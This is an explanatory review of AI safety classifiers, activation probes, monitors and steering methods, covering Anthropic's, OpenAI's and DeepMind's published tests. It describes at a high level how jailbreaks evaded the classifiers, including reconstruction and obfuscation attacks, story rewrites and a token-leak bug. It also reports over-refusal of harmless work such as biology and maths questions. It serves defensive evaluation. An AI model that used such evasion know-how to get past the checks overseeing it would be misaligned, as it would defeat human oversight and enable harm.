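# Evaluating runtime safety overlays and parametric control methods for language models

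## What are runtime safety overlays and parametric controls?

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token by running the text so far through billions of fixed numbers, called weights, that its developer set during training. Training usually ends with safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Many developers then add more safety mechanisms to the finished model, called the underlying model. A runtime safety overlay acts while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The most common example is a safety classifier, a separate model that predicts whether a request or an answer is harmful. A parametric control changes the model's behaviour through adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a signal added to its internal state, or a small patch to its weights.

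Developers of the strongest models now rely on such layers when deciding what they can release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, including refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it and detection of misuse after it happens.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer uploads a file to a chatbot and asks why it crashes the company's web server. The question is ordinary, but a good answer could also help someone attack the server, so several safety layers may affect how the chatbot responds.

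The developer places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company puts its rules on when the model must ask for confirmation during computer use in the system prompt, partly because it can update them quickly there. OpenAI trained the model to follow such instructions, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

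The input check comes next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for the company's Claude Fable models, explains that classifiers run on every request and also cover whatever else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. The programmer's file could therefore trigger a block even if the question alone would not. For most blocks, Anthropic uses a fallback, meaning a less capable model answers instead. Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

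If the request passes, the underlying model processes it, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe, which is a small classifier, can read these activations, and a steering vector can change them. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) expresses the change as h' = h + λd, where h is the original activations, d is a direction in activation space and λ is the adjustable strength. OpenAI uses probes in two of its three GPT-5.6 models. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text streaming to the user, runs a separate check on it, and then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train new probes for each one.

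After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, then the computation repeats for the next token. A decoding control intervenes when the token is drawn. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that filters out candidate tokens that fail a safety criterion. A single number limits how often the filter interferes with an answer that would have been safe without it.

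The output check runs on the model's answer, in many systems while the model is still writing it. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks only whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, sorts the content into threat types and blocks the high-risk ones. When a model can run commands or use other tools, monitors can check its actions as well as its text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports monitoring all tool-using work in the external deployment for misaligned behaviour, and these monitors can stop a task halfway.

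The provider then logs the exchange. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that users of Claude Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Providers can use logs to find patterns that aren't visible in any single message. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold, sometimes by hand, and can move them to stricter blocking or ban them. So the programmer's conversation can affect how the system treats the same account later.

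### Which mechanism counts as what

| Where it acts | Mechanism | What the developer adjusts | Class | Changes weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | System prompt | Wording | Overlay | No |
| Request | Input classifier | Threshold | Overlay | No |
| Activations | Probe | Threshold | Overlay | No |
| Activations | Steering vector | Strength | Parametric control | No |
| Next-token choice | Decoding control | Decoding weight or threshold | Parametric control | No |
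| Answer or tool call | Output classifier, action monitor | Threshold | Overlay | No |
| After the exchange | Log review, account limits | Risk threshold | Overlay | No |
| Weights, before use | Weight patch, circuit breaker | Size of the change | Parametric control | Yes |

The two classes overlap. Steering and decoding controls act at runtime and leave the weights alone, so they would also qualify as overlays. They count as parametric controls here because they change which text the model writes, whereas a classifier's threshold only decides what happens to a text. Including the bottom row of the table is also a judgment call. A low-rank adapter, the usual form of weight patch, is a small set of extra numbers that a developer trains and adds to the original weights. Circuit breakers are a method of training a model so that its internal state is disrupted once harmful content begins to form.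 Both alter the weights, so neither is an overlay, but both are small, adjustable changes to a finished model and raise much the same questions as steering.

Other authors draw the lines elsewhere, so two papers that both report on "guardrails" may have tested quite different things. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of defences against attacks on language models, describe guardrails as mechanisms that leave the weights unchanged, yet they list circuit breaking among the guardrails that act during the model's computation. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put steering under "learning-based" control, with fine-tuning and low-rank adapters, and keep "system-based" control for system prompts, filters and monitors. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) has six stages, from training to output guard. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired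 Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, use "overlays" to mean the rules themselves, which they can swap without retraining, and not the machinery that enforces them.

### Why developers add layers after safety training

One reason to use a separate filter instead of more safety training is speed. Changing what a model refuses through training means retraining it and then checking that everything else it does still works. A filter avoids most of that work, and Ramnauth and colleagues name ease of updating as part of the appeal of such classifiers.

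It is harder to tell how quickly the changes happen in practice. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and lists an update to its biology classifier on 6 August. Four private testing organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June, and OpenAI had addressed all their findings, at the level of policies and system safeguards, by the launch on 9 July, which means several rounds of fixes in about five weeks. OpenAI also runs a round-the-clock response team for newly found attacks, which suggests that some fixes take days or less.

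A second advantage of overlays is that they can target one subject. Anthropic's fallback classifiers for Fable cover offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, and they leave most other work unaffected. Within a subject, though, an overlay can be quite imprecise. The biology classifier catches a large fraction of dual-use questions, including those about drug design, and Anthropic currently does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research.

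Overlays also let a company treat users differently without building two models. Claude Fable 5 is the safeguarded public version of Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a standard way to give vetted users access to Mythos 5, with no clear timeline. OpenAI already had programmes for verified security researchers and life-science organisations. These programmes loosen the safeguards, but monitoring continues and the highest-risk categories stay blocked. Companies can now also train a model to treat users differently. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as high-risk.

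Another argument for using both refusals and classifiers is that they may fail independently. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, hoping the two will not make the same mistakes. If they don't, an attacker has to find a single request that defeats both.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues that wrapping a model, instead of fine-tuning it, avoids the usual trade-off between safety and capability. That seems only partly right. The underlying model keeps all its capabilities, but users can't benefit from them when the filter blocks a harmless request. How often this happens depends on how strict the developer makes the filter.

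### Attack success, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier typically scores each request or answer, and if the score is above a threshold, it blocks the text or escalates it to a further check. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags. In the example below, the same classifier screens 1,000 invented requests, 100 attacks and 900 harmless, at two thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1.

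| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked by the classifier | 90 | 70 |
| Attacks let through, but refused by the model | 6 | 18 |
| Attacks that produce the harmful result | 4 | 12 |
| **Attack success rate** | **4%** | **12%** |
| Harmless requests flagged | 45 | 9 |
| **False-positive rate** | **5%** | **1%** |

Raising the threshold spares 36 harmless users but lets eight more attacks succeed. No threshold improves both numbers, so the developer would need a better classifier to do that.

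The middle rows matter when comparing studies. At the lower threshold, ten attacks get past the classifier, but only four succeed because the underlying model refuses the other six. Wang and colleagues report the share of attacks that pass the guardrail separately from the attack success rate, because a low success rate may be due in large part to the model's own refusals. They also measure the delay and extra memory use that a guardrail adds, which can rule out a method that does well on the other two measures.

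Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than the table does. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about ten harmless requests for each attack, even if it caught every attack. Developers therefore often decide first how much refusal they will tolerate and accept whatever protection comes with it. For instance, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds so that its classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

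Attackers can also try more than once. OpenAI accounts for this in some of its tests of Astra by giving the attacker n attempts and counting the defence as successful only if all n fail. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance will be higher for someone who learns from each failure and probably lower for someone who keeps resending the same failed prompt.

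### What a tester can see

Results also depend on how much of the system the tester can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. A black-box tester can only send text requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, safety classifier outputs and some activations. With white-box access, a tester can view and change all the activations, use gradients (which show how a small change in one number would shift the output) and examine the classifiers separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes the weights in white-box access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can offer much of white-box access through an interface while keeping the weights on its servers.

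Someone with only text access to a commercial model can test its filters, but steering and decoding controls require access to the model's activations or token scores, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes. Outside researchers therefore mostly have to study those methods on models with public weights.

A tester may also see more than a real attacker would. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed its outside testers the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' labels in real time. If testers can't break a system with that much help, that is better evidence that the system is robust than if they had seen only text, but an ordinary attacker might need longer to find a break that they did find.

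Which layers were switched on matters just as much. OpenAI runs the main jailbreak tests in its system cards without its production classifiers, so the reported percentages describe the underlying model, not the product people use. Charnock and colleagues want testers to be able to turn classifiers off, because otherwise a tester who gets no dangerous answer cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or a filter hid it.

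### Three objections

The first objection is that attackers can bypass the overlay. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and attackers can keep looking for one long after the developer has finished testing. If they find a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, it matters little that the overlay stops other attacks.

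Overlays and controls may also fail in situations that nobody tested. Developers tune them on examples they have collected, but users bring languages, file formats and long tasks that those examples don't include. Good results on a static test set (a fixed list of known attack prompts) may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in use.

The last objection is that an overlay doesn't change the underlying model. It can keep a dangerous answer from the user while the model remains able to produce it, which Siddiqui and colleagues call suppression, as opposed to removal. Anyone who gets access to the model without the overlay, such as through stolen weights or a faulty configuration, also gets the dangerous ability.

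## How do safety classifiers work, and how well have they done in tests?

How well a classifier resists jailbreaks depends on what its developer trained it on and which parts of the conversation it checks. Anthropic has described both in two papers on a method it calls Constitutional Classifiers, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues replaced that pair with a design that needs far less compute.

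### Training a classifier from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language, with a harmful part and a harmless part. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the harmless part covers topics such as school chemistry and the properties of household products. The harmless part matters because a classifier trained only on weapons questions could learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

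A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write the harmful examples. The model wrote requests for each category, followed by harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. Anthropic multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. It also had a model invent new attacks, and it added harmless requests from contractors. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for real examples.

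Anthropic fine-tuned two Claude models on this data, one as an input classifier and one as an output classifier. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate crosses a set threshold.

Cutting off an answer halfway helps only if the dangerous part hasn't appeared yet. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to attack prompts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases (about 1.2%) the user would already have seen harmful information before the output classifier stopped the answer. They also found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation in the data generally improved robustness, so a developer who spends more can probably get a better classifier.

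### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme with HackerOne, a company that organises security testing. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten questions about weapons. Anyone who found a single technique that got answers to all ten could earn up to $15,000.

A language model graded the submitted answers using a rubric for each question. To build each rubric, Anthropic collected answers from a model without safeguards and had a model turn them into a checklist of key information. A submitted answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score.

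None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met the standard on more than five. They estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours testing, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is the basis for the paper's more cautious figure of 3,000 hours.

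Sharma and colleagues focus on techniques that work on every question because, they argue, a non-expert trying to build a weapon needs reliable help with many steps in a row. In their toy model, each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If the safeguards let an attacker get the full answer 60% of the time and the half-detailed one otherwise, the average success rate per step falls from 95% to 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the whole process falls from about 8% to about two in a million. This result depends heavily on the steps being independent, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people can notice a mistake and ask a follow-up question.

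The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for Anthropic to release it. The company then built a second version, covering only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless content and recalibrated thresholds. On a large set of automated attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

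These two sets of results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that was too strict to use. The usable version faced automated attacks, including some types left out of its training data, but the paper reports no comparable human effort against it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later disclosed that a bounty programme for the first generation had turned up one universal jailbreak. It was probably found in the public demo that followed the paper. According to The Decoder (2025), the demo was due to run from 3 to 10 February 2025.

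The bounty also exposed weaknesses outside the classifiers. Most of the best-scoring reports exploited the rubric, for example with very long answers that picked up extra points, so the scores probably overstate how much useful help the testers got. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged a response. Fixing the error solved that case, but a real attacker could exploit such an error just as they could exploit a weakness in the classifier.

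### Judging the answer together with the request

In further testing, two kinds of attack got past the 2025 design. Reconstruction attacks hide the request from the input classifier, and output obfuscation attacks disguise the answer so that the output classifier labels it harmless. Both exploit the fact that neither classifier receives the whole exchange.

Such attacks also tend to make the underlying model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive a poor answer. This is not a reliable safeguard, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

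Anthropic's fix was an exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then keeps scoring the answer in the context of the request, in small batches as the model writes it. Anthropic didn't need a new training method because its existing input classifier did this well. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model had to process every answer.

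To reduce the computing power required, Anthropic added a classifier that uses less of it in front of the original one, an arrangement called a cascade. The first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't interrupt the user, so the developer can set the first classifier's threshold very low.

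Suppose that running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. The first-stage classifier takes about a third of that and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger reduction, a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of just under two.

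### A probe that scores every token

In that cascade, the first stage accounts for about 77% of the cost, so the obvious next step was to make it cheaper. A probe can do this because it reuses activations that the underlying model has already computed. Anthropic's probe is linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its estimate at token t is:

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

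Here ψ_t is a single list of the activations at that token from all the model's layers. W is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets, called the logit, can be any number, and the function σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation needed by the probe with that needed by a small external classifier. They take Google's Gemma 3 27B as the underlying model, assuming 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. An external classifier with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many.

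A single token can trigger a high score for no good reason, so during training the probe averages its logits over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) × Σ (Wᵀψ_{t−k} + b), for k from 0 to M − 1

Anthropic found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and that much shorter or much longer windows did worse. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, so it needs to store only one number between tokens.

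Choosing the probe's training targets is harder, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange but the probe has to score every token. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling that paragraph harmless in the dangerous answer and for calling it harmful in the other. The probe would end up giving the paragraph a 50% probability of being harmful.

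Anthropic's solution is to weight the tokens unequally:

Loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the correct label. The weights w_t are a softmax, which gives most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The sum in its denominator runs over all the scored tokens s. τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the softmax favors the highest-scoring tokens.

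For example, suppose a harmful answer has three scored tokens, with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3. The probe scores the first two tokens as harmless and the last as harmful, which is what a streaming system needs. With equal weights, the average penalty would be about 2.7, nearly all of it from the first two tokens. With softmax weights, the last token gets 99.8% of the weight and the penalty drops to about 0.06. If the same three scores came from a harmless answer, the last one would be a false alarm, and softmax weights would raise the penalty from about 1.0 to about 3.0. The developer wants this too, since one false alarm is enough to cut off a streamed answer.

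Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by people whose attempts were not in the training data. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, slightly more often than against a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and less often than against a classifier a third that size. The probe did worse without the averaging, without the softmax weights, or when it read fewer layers. The test set was static, however, and included no exchanges longer than 20,000 tokens. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers did.

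### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange, and if its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 takes a look as well. The system then combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the answer would continue, because a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score.

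Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers. This is probably because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure performance, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. This probably matters little for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

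Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is about 0.055 units on the scale used above, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade, which matches the eightfold saving in the paper. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

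### Red-teaming the four designs

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design in a similar bounty programme, but with eight target questions and top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. They kept the same rubric and 50% standard. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes that standard on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Compute cost (old pair = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
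|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions. Four attacks on the old pair of classifiers had gotten answers to all eight, after 27 hours of work on average.

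The large fall in compute is hard to dispute. The fall in vulnerabilities is less certain because the counts are small. At the old pair's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The evidence that exchange classifiers in general reduce vulnerabilities is stronger. Across the three systems that use them, testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. This is less than half the old rate, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 20.

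Both calculations wrongly treat queries as interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues count vulnerabilities per query because the systems received unequal amounts of testing, but this measure improves whenever testers send more hopeless queries. Anthropic may have encouraged such queries by no longer charging them against testers' credits from the two-stage system onwards. Testers of the final system averaged about 114 attempts an hour. But Anthropic also gave testers sample questions with their rubrics and offered larger rewards for universal attacks, both of which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. The underlying model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It is hard to say how these changes combined to affect the results.

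Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of target questions in a domain, but their headline result of "no universal jailbreak" refers to attacks that get answers to all eight questions. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final system yielded answers to at least six, so it was a universal jailbreak by the looser definition, at least if answers need only half the detail of an unguarded model's.

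According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries. A clean bounty result therefore shows that the system can hold off the kind of people who take part in bounties, given the time and rewards on offer, but skilled attackers may still get through. The paper gives no comparable expert result for the final system. Anthropic ran all of these tests. It recruited outsiders to carry out the attacks, but it wrote the rules, set the grading standard and decided what to publish.

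How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair for their comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Nobody appears to have checked how many of the refused requests were harmless, so 0.05% is best read as an upper limit on the share of all traffic that the system wrongly refuses.

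An average over all traffic also obscures how unevenly the classifiers affect users. Most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry or biology, and the 2025 classifiers had a more noticeable effect on people who asked about chemistry. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 later caused practical problems for professional biologists.

### OpenAI's monitors

The first stage of OpenAI's system checks only for a topic, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of harm. This should make OpenAI's first stage harder to evade, since an attacker has to hide the whole subject and not just the bad intent. However, the safety reasoner, which uses more compute, then has to process a lot of harmless material.

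OpenAI reports that the full system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the system may do better on typical ones. Still, missing almost one in five cybersecurity examples is a lot for a set that OpenAI's own staff put together. The company gives no false-positive rate alongside these figures.

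SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has run external tests of OpenAI's models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts with its safeguards on and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on the same test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the high-risk prompts and answered 95.3% of the safe ones, so it stopped more dangerous requests than Sol but also left more harmless ones unanswered. These figures combine the model's own refusals with the classifiers' blocks, so we can't tell from them which of the two improved.

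The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-5.6 much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's testers found Anthropic's final system. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. This doesn't show that OpenAI's classifiers are worse, because the institute could see the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and because dangerous cybersecurity requests look far more like ordinary work than questions about nerve agents do.

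### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind has had the same difficulty with cybersecurity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read only the user's input and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested them on several kinds of prompts that differed from the training data, including prompts of nearly a million tokens in which the attack is a small part of a huge collection of code. Google has since deployed similar probes in its Gemini models.

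| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | AI-disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| DeepMind's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

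The simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 are harmful, they make up about 0.01% of the average, and the probe misses nearly everything. Using the highest running average solves this, but gives a long prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm, and the probe flags 13.6% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, DeepMind selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens, using learned weights, and scores the prompt by the highest of these averages. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

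Anthropic's probe could have the same problem, because it also uses a running average and can raise a flag at any token. It may not, because Anthropic trained it with the softmax weights to suppress false alarms, and the refusal rate on real traffic was low. Anthropic's published comparison of probes stopped at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the problem occurs in longer text.

DeepMind also built a cascade, but with a different rule for when to escalate. It lets a request through if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. Only the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total, go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can never block anything alone. Kramár and colleagues found that their cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. They also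 weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a developer with different priorities might prefer a different detector.

The last column of the table is the most worrying. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack once, as part of a story, and kept the versions that still produced harmful answers. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them. A single rewrite was often enough to get past this probe, although Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because an attacker has less control over a model's activations than over its text. That may be true of some attacks. Kramár and colleagues also write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, which are tuned against the particular defence.

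## How do parametric controls change what a model does?

Google DeepMind's probes only read a model's activations, whereas steering changes them while the model is writing.

### Adding and removing a direction

To build a steering vector, a developer needs two sets of texts that differ mainly in the behaviour of interest, such as toxic and neutral comments. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages them for each set and subtracts one average from the other. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) built a refusal vector this way from 416 harmful requests and 512 harmless ones, using the activations at the last token of each request.

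A layer's activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what happens. Suppose two toxic comments give the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two neutral ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives a vector of length 1:

v = (0.6, 0.8)

The toxicity score of an activation h is its component along v, written v·h, which here is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The toxic comments average 7 on this scale and the neutral ones average 2. A developer can then change h in two ways:

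Addition: h' = h + αv

Removal: h' = h − (v·h)v

A negative strength α steers the model away from toxicity. Suppose the model is midway through a rude answer and its activation is (4, 3).

| Change | New activation | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Add, α = 2 | (5.2, 4.6) | 6.8 |
| Add, α = −1 | (3.4, 2.2) | 3.8 |
| Add, α = −2.8 | (2.32, 0.76) | 2.0 |
| Add, α = −10 | (−2, −5) | −5.2 |
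| Remove | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 |

Removal needs no tuning, but it sets the score to 0, which is below the 2 that ordinary neutral text scores. An α of −2.8 brings this activation to the neutral average, but the same α lowers an average neutral comment's score from 2 to −0.8, below the scores of both neutral comments in the example. At α = −10, the activation is far from both sets, and the model may stop writing sensible sentences.

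Finding a good α is therefore mostly trial and error. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, as Vu and Nguyen point out, so a strength that works at one layer may be far too weak at another. Steering can also damage unrelated abilities, and *PatchBench* (2026) aims to measure this damage.

### Steering only when a detector fires

If a developer adds a refusal vector to every request, the model starts refusing everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give the example of a small Qwen model that declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their solution, known as CAST, uses a second vector c as a detector:

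h' = h + f(s) · α · v, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here s measures how closely h lines up with c, and θ is a threshold. In some layers the rule is reversed, so steering starts when s falls below θ.

To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired each one with a harmless instruction. To find the refusal vector v, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a helpful answer. They used an automatic search to choose the detector's layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and set α by hand. Developers can combine detectors into rules, such as refusing hate speech or adult content, or refusing anything that is not about legal advice.

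In the main result, the steered models refused harmful prompts while still answering most harmless ones. The Qwen model now answered the question about the euro, which counts as a success when measured by refusal rate, even though its list of countries began with the European Union, which is not a country.

CAST can misclassify prompts, like any classifier. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that every model steered with CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the maths questions fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them.

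The detector can also miss cases that need steering, and raising α doesn't help when it does. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which varies the steering strength instead of switching steering on and off, found that CAST often failed to activate in the small Gemma 2 2B model and reduced toxicity only slightly at any strength. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses arithmetic on the weights to get selective refusal, the CAST software runs its check only while the model processes the prompt. Steering therefore never starts if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

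Some newer methods adapt more than whether steering is on or off. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes SADI, which builds a new steering vector for each input based on the input's meaning.

### Rotating instead of adding

Many current models rescale their activations before each main computation, so the direction of an activation matters more than its length. Vu and Nguyen therefore steer by rotation. They choose a two-dimensional plane within activation space and turn the part of the activation that lies in the plane to an angle φ, without changing its length:

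h' = h − p + |p|(cos φ · b₁ + sin φ · b₂)

Here p is the part of h in the plane and |p| is its length. The vector b₁ is the direction of the behaviour, such as refusal, and b₂ is a direction perpendicular to it. Vu and Nguyen derive b₂ from how the refusal vector varies between layers.

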